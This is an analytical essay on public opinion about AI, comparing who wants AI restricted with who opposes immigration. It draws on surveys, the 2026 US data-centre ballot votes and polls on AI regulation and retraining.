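In most Western countries, opponents of immigration tend to be older and less educated than average. If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, less educated people should also be more likely to want AI restricted, even if it barely affects their own work. Many polls compare how much job loss different groups expect, but this doesn't show who wants restrictions. A student, for example, can expect AI to shrink the job market and still oppose slowing it down.

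Few surveys report which groups favour specific restrictions, such as a tax or a ban. The closest substitutes are questions about whether AI is advancing too fast and whether it needs regulation. Both are loose measures, because people who want a slower pace may not want other restrictions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) cites a September poll in which Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

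### Education

More educated people are consistently more favourable to immigration, but the best evidence suggests they support AI regulation more strongly than less educated people do. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* draws on a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Other things being equal, the most educated respondents scored 0.66 points higher than the least educated on a seven-point scale of support for regulating AI. People with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher than those with low incomes.

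This contradicts the prediction that less educated people want more restriction, but it is only a partial test. The analysis doesn't control for people's exposure to AI, and people can agree that AI "requires regulation" without wanting less of it.

Respondents to the same survey also had to choose between proposals to protect people's safety and proposals to promote innovation. Most preferred safety, but this preference was 8.5 percentage points weaker among people with high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Advantaged people therefore seem to support rules more in general, but are less inclined to put safety ahead of innovation. Their weaker preference for safety is closer to the immigration pattern, although the comparison can't separate education from income and occupation.

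Surveys differ on whether less educated people worry more about AI. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier research in which less educated people were more sceptical or fearful of AI. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) describes a European Commission survey in which fear of displacement was highest among younger, lower-income and less educated workers. But King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), based on British surveys from 16–29 April, found that 45% of graduate workers worried about AI replacing them in their job, compared with 34% of non-graduates. The British result fits the labour market competition hypothesis.

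### Age

Older people are usually more opposed to immigration than younger people. In the United States, young adults used to be the least worried about AI, but they are now about as worried as older adults. In 2024 and again on 22–28 June 2026, Pew Research Center asked about AI in daily life and about jobs.

| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Expect fewer US jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer US jobs, 2026 |
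|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 47% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 56% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 59% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

Adults under 30 are now as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, and more likely than people over 65, most of whom have retired. They are also the most pessimistic about AI's wider effects. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of Americans from 17–23 February, in which 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people over 65.

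The youngest Americans expect the most harm from AI, but there is no sign that they are more likely than older people to want it restricted. In the February survey, they were no more likely than others to say that AI is advancing too quickly, with between 61% and 65% of every age group saying so. In the seven-country survey, support for regulation rose with age, and people over 65 scored 0.60 points higher than those aged 18 to 34.

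A Morgan Stanley survey of 2,000 American consumers in late September 2026 seems to contradict Pew's. Peck reported in *Women don't like AI. They have reasons* (2026) that among people under 55, positive views of AI led negative ones by about 25 percentage points, while among older people negative views led by 14. The results may differ because the surveys asked different questions. Morgan Stanley asked for people's overall perception of AI, so a student who finds chatbots useful could answer positively and still tell Pew that AI will be bad for society in the long run.

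British students are both more hopeful and more alarmed about AI than the general public. In the King's surveys, 43% of students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public. But 34% of students also expected AI to eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public.

### Gender

Men and women differ only slightly and inconsistently in their views on immigration, but the gap on AI is wide and appears in nearly every survey. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), based on the February survey, reports that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. Only 11% of women expected it to be good for society, half the share among men.

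In the Morgan Stanley survey, positive views of AI led negative ones by 30 percentage points among men, while negative views led by 1 point among women. Among people with a negative view, 44% of women and 36% of men said they didn't want a data centre near their home. Objecting to a nearby data centre is closer to demanding restrictions than a general dislike of AI is, but these figures leave out people who like AI and would still object to living near one.

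Self-interest could explain part of the gap, because women hold many of the administrative and clerical jobs that AI threatens. In Britain, 41% of women and 34% of men saw generative AI as a threat to their job security in spring 2025, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. But the gap also exists among people who haven't started a career. In the King's surveys, 52% of male students and 39% of female students thought AI was positive for humanity.

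The seven-country survey found no difference between men and women in support for regulation, but its statistical model controlled for how risky people thought AI was. If women want more regulation because they see more risk, that difference won't appear in a model that compares men and women who see the same level of risk.

### Occupation and class

Americans in different industries hold similar views on immigration, even though their industries face very different levels of competition from immigrants. The evidence on AI is mixed. Support for regulation rose with exposure in Grant and colleagues' research in Britain and the United States, but it didn't differ between occupational groups in the seven-country survey.

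Class differences in job fears are larger, and they don't match how exposed each class's jobs are to AI. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* describes research led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel, for which YouGov surveyed more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, including Britain. In Britain, 58% of people who called themselves working class saw generative AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. Among people in professional and managerial roles, 41% saw it as an opportunity.

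Manual workers are generally less exposed to generative AI than professionals. Their greater fear may reflect experience of earlier job losses, or a belief that they would struggle to find other work. Professionals may see more ways for AI to replace them but also more ways to profit from it.

Employers are the most optimistic group. In the King's surveys, 48% of them expected AI to create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, compared with 17% of the public. Employers were also the group most opposed to taxing companies that replace workers with AI, although more than half expected AI's economic benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Employers have often supported immigration too, because it gives them more workers to choose from. On both issues, self-interest is easier to see in employers' views than in the views of people who might lose their jobs.

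### Wealthy and emerging economies

Countries divide differently over AI than over immigration. In international surveys from the late 2010s, Canada and Australia were among the countries most welcoming to immigrants and Hungary was among the least, so opposition to immigration doesn't simply rise with a country's wealth.

The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. The United States and Canada had the largest net share of people who thought AI would make society worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most optimistic, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany,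 Italy and Spain.

Canadians are therefore among the most welcoming to immigrants and the most wary of AI, although they have become less welcoming since 2023. Hungarians are very hostile to immigrants but fairly relaxed about AI. In Stoeckel's survey, 29% of Hungarians who didn't use generative AI saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 48% of British non-users. Among users, the figures were 16% in Hungary and 21% in Britain.

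A country's political system may be part of the explanation. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used surveys of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They compared each country's average acceptance of AI with its score on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10. In simplified form, their model is:

acceptance of AI = α + β × democracy score + controls

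Kiss and Rosa-García found that more democratic countries tend to accept AI less (β = −0.133 without controls). The coefficient shrank to −0.046 but remained statistically significant after they controlled for national income, age, education, the share of women and how much people knew about AI. On that estimate, a country that scores five points higher on democracy scores about 0.23 points lower on AI acceptance, which they say is measured from 1 to 7. Accounting for democracy also reduced the gap in acceptance between emerging and advanced economies by 35–40%.

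Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who live with opaque government decisions get used to them and so object less to opaque machines. The pattern also holds with democracy scores from 2017, so AI's recent effects on politics can't have produced it. But the study covers only 47 countries, and other differences between them could explain the pattern. Online panels may also over-represent educated city dwellers in poorer countries, and people under authoritarian governments may hesitate to criticise a technology that their leaders promote.

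People can accept AI and still want rules for it. In the seven-country survey, support for regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa, where it was still substantial. Wealthy and emerging economies differed more clearly when respondents had to choose between safety and innovation. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weakest in India and China. In China, it was not statistically significant.

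### The two patterns side by side

The table compares the groups that oppose immigration with those that worry about AI or want it limited. The judgement in the last column is about limits on AI, not job fears.

| | Who opposes immigration | Who fears AI will cost jobs | Who wants AI limited | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Less educated people | Surveys disagree | More educated people, on regulation in general | Different |
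| Age | Older people | In the US, adults under 65 more than those over 65 | Older people in the seven-country survey; no age difference in the US on whether AI is too fast | Unclear |
| Gender | Little consistent difference | Women in most surveys | Women in the US, on whether AI is too fast | Different |
| Occupation | Little difference by job competition | Working-class people in Britain | Exposed workers in Britain and the US, but no difference between broad groups in seven countries | Unclear |
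| Country | No simple division by wealth | Publics in advanced economies seem most pessimistic | Wealthy countries prefer safety to innovation more strongly | Different |

No row is a clear match. The party patterns also differ. Democrats are friendlier to immigration than Republicans, but AP-NORC found that they are more likely to say AI is developing too fast. Individuals can still favour limits on both, as the substituters in Borwein and Magistro's 2023 survey tended to. Group averages show only that a campaign against AI would have to recruit many people who don't usually support campaigns against immigration, such as women and graduates.

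### Does using AI reduce hostility to it?

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice, especially when people meet as equals and work towards a common goal. Later research mostly supports this contact hypothesis, although seeing the Spanish speakers on Boston's train platforms increased prejudice among commuters who had no reason to talk to them. If the hypothesis applies to AI, people who use AI should be less hostile to it.

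People who don't use AI appear more worried about it than those who do. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* describes a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, probably conducted in 2025 since it included questions about 2024 earnings. Non-users were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call AI a threat to jobs in general, and 18 points more likely to call it a threat to their own career. Education and age made no significant difference to either answer. Stoeckel found the same divide in all eight European countries.

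These comparisons don't show that using AI changes anyone's mind, because people choose whether to use it. Those who already dislike AI are likely to avoid it, a problem that statisticians call selection:

gap between non-users and users = effect of using AI + gap that would exist anyway

An invented example shows how large the second part can be. Of 1,000 workers, half like new technology and half distrust it. Among those who like it, 90% use AI and 10% call it a threat to jobs. Among those who distrust it, 40% use AI and 70% call it a threat. Using AI doesn't change anyone's opinion.

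| | Users | Users who see a threat | Non-users | Non-users who see a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 who like technology | 450 | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| 500 who distrust it | 200 | 140 | 300 | 210 |
| All 1,000 | 650 | 185 (28%) | 350 | 215 (61%) |

In this example, nobody has learned anything from using AI, yet non-users are still 33 percentage points more likely than users to see it as a threat. The gap in the real survey is slightly smaller.

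There is evidence of this kind of selection. In Pew's February survey, six in ten Americans who didn't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. Less than a third cited not knowing how to use them. In the Economic Innovation Group's survey, workers who thought hard work was no longer valued, found good jobs scarce or disliked their own careers were 18 to 26 points more likely than others to see AI as a threat to jobs. These general beliefs explained more of the variation in fear than AI use did.

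In the British experiment of July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues randomly assigned some people to use ChatGPT, and those people became less keen on government limits on AI. Because the assignment was random, selection can't explain the change. Contact can therefore reduce hostility, at least briefly. But everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, so it didn't show how people who avoid AI would react. The technology has also become far more capable since then.

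If using AI caused the whole 31-point gap, the rise in chatbot use from 33% of American adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026 should have cut the share who expect job losses by about 5 points (0.16 × 31). Instead, Pew recorded a rise of 7 points, to 71%. News of layoffs or of better models could have outweighed a calming effect, but comparisons between groups also give reason to doubt that use explains the whole gap. Women have almost caught up with men in using chatbots without becoming as positive about AI, and adults under 30 use chatbots most and are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society.

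Workers who use generative AI in their jobs appear more worried about losing them to it than workers who don't. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, those who used generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25%, compared with 18% among those who didn't. The researchers asked non-users only in the last wave, so a change in mood over time could affect the comparison.

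Workers also estimated the risk 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours a week they used AI, even when compared with workers of similar background in the same broad occupational group. The more fearful users were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, and less likely to use it for writing (about a third did, compared with nearly half of the less fearful). Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers learn from experience whether AI can do the core of their job. They found no significant effect of AI on layoffs or job postings in exposed occupations, so this fear seems to come before any widespread loss of work.

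Selection could also affect this result. A worker who already fears for her job may use AI more to keep up, and a company that pushes its staff to use AI may also be planning to cut jobs. In the King's surveys, 64% of employers said that investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging them to use AI, and 22% had already made people redundant or reduced hiring because of AI.

The two American surveys measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether users or non-users fear more for their own work. The Economic Innovation Group counted people who used AI only at home as users, and made workers choose between calling AI a threat to their career, an opportunity or neither. A programmer who sees a 30% chance of losing her job to AI and a good chance of a pay rise might choose "opportunity", yet she would raise the average fear in Hartley's survey.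 In Germany, 37% of respondents said generative AI was both a threat and an opportunity for their job security when Stoeckel's team allowed that answer, according to the University of Exeter's *Research shows social divides in how Germans use and perceive Generative AI*.

Allport's conditions suggest why the kind of contact might matter. A manager who drafts letters with a chatbot is working with it towards a common goal and may come to like it, while a programmer who watches it write her code may see it as a competitor. This fits Ford's finding that heavy users draw a closer link between the threat to workers generally and the threat to themselves. As AI does more of the core work in each occupation, using it may reassure fewer people and alarm more.

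## Does worry about AI turn into votes?

If AI follows the immigration pattern, restrictions on it will win only when AI is salient (important to voters relative to other issues) and its opponents care more about it than its supporters do. The American elections of 3 November 2026 were a first test, because dozens of places voted directly on data centres.

### How a minority can win on immigration

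Opponents of immigration often have influence out of proportion to their numbers. *Do Anti-immigration Voters Care More?*, by the political scientist Alexander Kustov, documents one reason. In virtually every country and year, people who opposed immigration considered the issue more important than people who favoured it did. The paper draws on several surveys, including a European one from June and July 2019.

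Suppose 60% of voters favour immigration and 40% oppose it, and that 5% of supporters and 15% of opponents vote mainly on this issue. Those supporters make up 3% of all voters and those opponents 6%, so a candidate who sides with the minority gains more votes than they lose. Kustov concludes that this asymmetry helps anti-immigration causes most when the issue is prominent. But the advantage may not last. The Niskanen Center's *The Two Sides of Immigration Backlash* describes his finding that the success of radical-right parties in Europe has softened views of immigrants.

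Local arrivals can also move votes. Camarena and Tiburcio (2023), in *The Local Reaction to Unauthorized Mexican Migration to the US*, tracked migrants through the identity cards that Mexican consulates issue to citizens living abroad. A simple comparison of counties would mislead, because migrants choose where to live and may prefer places that are already changing politically. The researchers therefore used earlier migration to predict where new migrants would go. In simplified form:

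predicted inflow to a county = Σ (people leaving each Mexican municipality × share of its earlier migrants who settled in that county)

If many people leave one Mexican town, the counties where its earlier emigrants live will receive more migrants, regardless of local politics.

Unauthorised migration raised the Republican share of the vote in federal elections. In a later version of their paper, which covers 7.4 million migrants, Camarena and Tiburcio report that local governments also spent less overall and shifted money from education to policing and the courts. The average inflow was only 0.4% of a county's population, according to Marginal Revolution's *Immigration Backlash* (2023). In a summary for the Midwest Political Science Association, Camarena and Tiburcio write that lost jobs and wages played a minimal role in the shift to the right. Their other explanations include racial bias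 and residents moving away.

### Few voters put AI first

Gallup asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. It sorts the answers into categories, none of which is specific to AI. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", stayed at or below 1% from January to July 2026, while immigration ranged from 8% to 20% and stood at 12% in July (Gallup, 2026).

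Some worry about AI may be recorded under other categories, but little of it can be under the obvious one, unemployment or jobs, which only 1% of people named in the survey of 1–19 July. In the same survey, 24% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats named immigration. That gap is consistent with Kustov's asymmetry, although the question doesn't record whether people wanted more immigration or less.

Polls about the election itself gave similar results. In an October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote (cited in Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Was this the AI election?*). The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were the top issues in Gallup's October survey (Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Senior congressional aides didn't expect AI to matter much either. In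 a spring survey, 6% of them put AI or data centres among the three issues they thought would be most important to voters, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living (Punchbowl News (2026), *The Canvass Capitol Hill*).

These questions set a high bar, since a voter who ranks AI fourth may still use it to choose between two candidates who agree on the first three. Good Authority, a political science website, also points out that salience is relative because people have limited time and attention. AI could matter more to voters than it does now and still rank below a war.

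Kustov compared how much opponents and supporters of immigration care about the issue, but none of these polls does the same for AI. A Gallup question about local data centres is a rough substitute. Between 2 and 18 March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. About a quarter were in favour, including 7% who were strongly in favour (Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). So about two-thirds of opponents felt strongly, compared with fewer than a third of supporters.

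This looks like the immigration asymmetry, but people can feel strongly about an issue without considering it important. Someone may hate the idea of a data centre next door but never think about it until a company proposes one.

Opponents of data centres also need the asymmetry less because they are already the majority, whereas on immigration it can let a minority win. With 71% against and about 25% in favour, supporters would have to be nearly three times as likely as opponents to vote on the issue to match the opponents' votes (71 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.8).

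### The data centre votes of 3 November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict data centres in 10 states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

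*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts slightly differently and lists 42 questions in 39 places across eight states, with no industry wins. It must either leave out Harwood or classify its result differently. Of the 42 questions, 32 were binding. Some proposed bans, moratoria (temporary halts) or conditions on developers, while others asked voters to approve a project or a zoning change. The side opposed to data centres won between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote, with a median of 77.2%.

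Party made little difference. Miklian could match 38 of the places to 2024 presidential election results, and 29 of them had voted Republican. In Trenton, Ohio, where Donald Trump won 77.0% of the two-party vote, 79.7% of voters took the restrictive side. In Granville, Ohio, where Kamala Harris won 64.7%, 82.4% did. This counts against the view that parties decide what people want done about AI, since Trump has embraced the technology and his supporters still voted against data centres. But a ballot question has no party label, so Republicans could reject a data centre without feeling that they were voting against the president.

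These places weren't a random sample of the country. Mahoney reports that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so many of the towns already had organised opponents. Still, the results are fairly close to national opinion. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), published in June, surveyed more than 3,200 adults and found that about 65% opposed a data centre in their area and fewer than 20% supported one.

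The votes contradict a strict reading of the prediction, because restrictions won even though hardly anyone in national polls ranked AI as the top issue. The prediction fits elections between candidates better than it fits ballot measures. A voter who dislikes data centres but cares more about healthcare may have to choose between the two when she picks a senator. A ballot measure lets her vote on data centres separately, so the issue doesn't have to outrank any other. Data centres may also have been a major concern in the towns that voted on them, even if AI wasn't one nationally.

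Winning a vote or a moratorium doesn't always stop construction. Miklian compared 110 projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement with 788 other projects. By October 2026, builders had started work on 16% of the 110 and 47% of the others. But most of the 110 were new and had had less time to start. After Miklian adjusted for month of announcement and project size, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Many moratoria also exempt projects already under way. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications in March 2026 but let two projects continue.

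### Bills, water and AI itself

Opponents of data centres give mostly local and environmental reasons. In April, Gallup asked people to explain their position in their own words. Half the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher utility bills. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. According to Fortune (2026), a smaller share expressed unease about AI itself.

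More people cite AI when researchers ask about it directly. The University of Virginia team listed five possible influences on people's views, including AI development, and close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had considered all five. People readily agree that everything on a list matters, but they answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first. AI therefore seems to add to many people's opposition but to be the main reason for few of them.

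Electricity bills are prominent in accounts of the election. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists electricity costs among voters' concerns, along with land use and local control. In a 2026 Pew survey quoted in *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), 38% of Americans said data centres push up home energy costs, and only 6% saw a positive effect.

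That fear may not match what happened in the past. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centres slightly lowered electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, with each 10% increase in capacity reducing average residential prices by about 0.4%, or 60 cents on a $150 monthly bill. A statewide average can hide increases in particular places, and the estimate ends before much of the current building boom. But the finding resembles research on immigration and wages, where economists had trouble finding the losses people feared.

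Two other results suggest that bills are not the main reason for opposition. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of people who worried about the availability and cost of energy opposed a local data centre, compared with 65% of people who didn't. Opposition differed more by worry about the environment, at 78% among people who worried and 52% among people who didn't.

The second result concerns compensation. The University of Virginia team asked people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. If a household expected its electricity bill to rise by $20 a month, $10,000 would cover the increase for more than 40 years. People may name a high figure to get a better deal, and they may also want compensation for noise or a fall in the value of their house. But concern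 about household budgets is a less convincing explanation for people who would refuse any realistic sum.

### A local inflow or a planning dispute?

If data centres affect politics as immigrants do, opposition should rise where they arrive, and it does. Miklian followed American counties month by month from January 2017 to October 2026 and recorded when each first restricted data centres. On average, about one county in 1,000 did so each month. In the month a project was announced and the five months after, a county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher. The increase was much smaller after that.

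However, 57.5% of the 445 counties that adopted restrictions had no recorded project. Some may have had a secret one, because developers often negotiate with officials before the public hears anything. Others were probably preparing for an expected proposal or copying their neighbours. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new applications. Seven weeks later, the council in Waterloo, which is in a different county, also paused them. Residents there had pressed for a pause after learning that the city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar.

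The timing also suggests that the national debate played a part. Local governments adopted 534 of the 603 restrictions in 2026 and only 69 in the previous nine years. A local project may matter more once the country is arguing about the issue, as local immigration did in Hopkins's research. But companies also announced many new projects in 2026, which would have led to more disputes even without a national debate.

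Much of this also happens in fights over wind farms and gas drilling. Miklian cites research finding that New York residents were more likely to win a local ban on fracking if they worried about nearby drilling and few landowners stood to earn money from it. Data centres fit that description well. They use a lot of power and water but create few permanent jobs, so few residents have a reason to defend them. Immigrants, by contrast, often have local allies, including their employers.

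A ban on data centres is also a poor way for a town to protect itself from AI. If Waterloo turns a developer away, the company can build somewhere else, and a bookkeeper in Waterloo is just as likely to lose her job to software. A local ban does little to slow AI unless many other places adopt one too, but it works for voters who want to keep their neighbourhood quiet.

Yet more Americans oppose having a data centre in their area than a nuclear power plant. In the March survey, 71% opposed a data centre and 53% a nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. Dislike of AI could explain part of the difference, but so could the jobs and electricity that a nuclear plant provides.

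An experiment could separate the two. Researchers would describe the same building, with the same demand for water and power, and tell a random half of respondents that it would run AI and the other half that it would store films and bank records. Then:

effect of AI = opposition to the AI data centre − opposition to the same data centre for other uses

A large difference would mean that voters were using planning rules to object to AI. Until someone runs the experiment, the reasons people give suggest that this is a planning dispute. There is also no evidence yet that data centres change how people vote for candidates, the way unauthorised migration did. Researchers could test this by comparing changes in party support between counties with and without an announced data centre, while accounting for how developers choose where to build.

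### AI in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and analysts disagree about how much AI helped them. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their use of growing anxiety about AI and technology. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy.

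Texas shows how that could work. James Talarico, who won the Senate race, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which one research group expects to cost $3.3 billion. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, had called for a moratorium. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a local organiser as saying that rural voters saw the same people closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers". This complaint is about fairness and public money and isn't specific to AI, but data centres gave candidates a way to connect AI to issues that voters already ranked highly.

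The Republicans' fall in the election polls had many other causes, and the Democrats hadn't persuaded most Americans on AI beforehand. In Pew's survey of 6–12 July, 51% of Americans said they agreed with neither party on AI policy (Pew Research Center (2026)).

Leading the Future, a campaign group that aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, began with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others. By mid-October it had reported no new donations for the last quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become major funders (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). If both sides now have committed donors and organisers, restrictions on AI could advance in legislatures even if AI never becomes a top issue for voters.

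Worry about AI can also keep people out of politics, because those who think a technology is unstoppable have little reason to vote against it. Researchers in Munich and Vienna found that seeing AI as a job killer lowers political participation. Turnout fell in American counties more exposed to robots. In the petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, no message about AI made people more willing to sign.

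Opposition to data centres may have escaped this problem because residents can see who will decide and when. A bookkeeper who fears that her firm will replace her with software has no such hearing to attend. Miklian found that local reporters in 15 counties announced the date of a coming hearing, vote or public meeting, typically 12 days ahead, and that residents turned up or spoke in 11 of those counties.

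## What kinds of AI regulation does this opinion support?

People who worry about AI may want restrictions on AI, policies that help workers adjust (such as retraining and income support), or some of each. The support a pollster finds for one policy therefore depends on which other policies are offered as options.

### A ban is usually the second choice

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted on 10–11 June 2026, in which respondents had to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe, over no regulation by 63% to 17%. However, they preferred mandatory safety and security standards over the ban by 66% to 21%.

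Other pollsters have also found that people's answers depend on the options offered. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans about an immediate pause without making them choose between that and something milder. Quinnipiac University gave people four options for how fast American companies should develop AI.

| Poll | Choice on offer | Support for a halt |
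|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | Support or oppose a pause pending proof of safety | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | Temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September 2026 | Four options on the pace of development | 30% |

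Another 47% in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, Americans also wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances.

Between a fifth and a third of Americans therefore seem to prefer a halt to any other option, and many more would accept one if the alternative were no rules. Companies that defeat every proposal for standards could increase support for a ban.

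Support for banning data centres also depends on the alternative. In the June survey, 57% of voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no rules specific to AI. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI had to meet rules on safety, security, transparency and job protections such as retraining, support for the ban fell to 38%, so at least a third of its supporters switched. The survey can't show which of these rules changed their minds. Gallup found that 71% opposed a local data centre, but its question included no such conditions, and the votes of November 2026 seldom offered any.

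The institute's wording probably made the standards more appealing, because voters read that they would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. But when Quinnipiac asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed.

### Retraining leads when it is on the list

Those polls were about making AI safe. When researchers ask what governments should do about lost jobs, the top choice is a policy that helps workers adjust. In the survey of Americans and Canadians that Northeastern University reported, retraining was the most popular option among supporters of every party. Regulation came second overall and a larger safety net third. The survey is at least two years old.

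Retraining may be popular partly because the term is vague. Magistro asks whether it means teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. One bookkeeper might picture a course in AI accounting software, while another pictures a nursing diploma. Both would tell a pollster that they support retraining, even though the course makes sense if bookkeepers have a future and the diploma makes sense if they don't.

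*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the way people hear about automation changes what they want done about it. The researchers surveyed 8,033 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States on 11–28 March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Everyone read about a manufacturer introducing computer-based technology, but the details varied at random. One group read only about losses, with up to 150 people out of work and lower wages for the rest. A second read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices could fall. The third saw four tables with figures for prices, jobs and wages.

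Respondents then rated the fairness of the company's decision from 1 (lowest) to 5. The average was 3.23 among people who had read only about losses, 3.37 among those who saw figures and 3.68 among those who read the vague description. Those who read the vague description may have imagined a better trade-off than the tables showed. In the average table, prices fell by about 21% and the company gained 67 high-skilled jobs, but it lost 100 low-skilled ones and cut the pay of the remaining low-skilled workers by a quarter.

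Prices mattered most. The average rating was 3.52 when the technology halved the product's price and 3.19 when the price stayed the same. This may reflect self-interest, since everyone buys things but few respondents could imagine losing a job at that factory.

The balance of good and bad news that people read about automation did not change which policies they wanted. Magistro and colleagues had expected people who read only about losses to be more supportive of protecting jobs, but all three groups gave similar answers about eight policies. Retraining was the most popular in every group. The experiment had no group that read nothing about automation, so it can't show whether reading such news affects policy preferences at all.

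Poll questions about protecting workers don't separate the two kinds of policy, since a government could protect workers by retraining them or by keeping machines out of their jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota who told the reporters he could picture driverless trucks running day and night on the interstate, may want something other than retraining.

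Support for adjustment policies could also grow if layoffs spread. The Argument, an American magazine, found in its polling that voters would back a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused some of the harms people fear. Its journalists pointed out that respondents may not have thought through details such as whether a basic income would be $15,000 or $50,000 a year.

### Do people agree on which uses are acceptable?

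If opinion on AI follows the immigration pattern, people in different occupations would probably agree on where to allow AI. Governments could then write rules for particular uses without setting one profession against another.

The public seems to share a rough sense of which tasks AI should do. CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) is based on a survey of 2,500 American adults on 16–19 March. Respondents were comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks, such as proofreading and searching online, but less comfortable with it diagnosing illness, doing their taxes, handling their money or driving their taxi. Young and old respondents differed only slightly.

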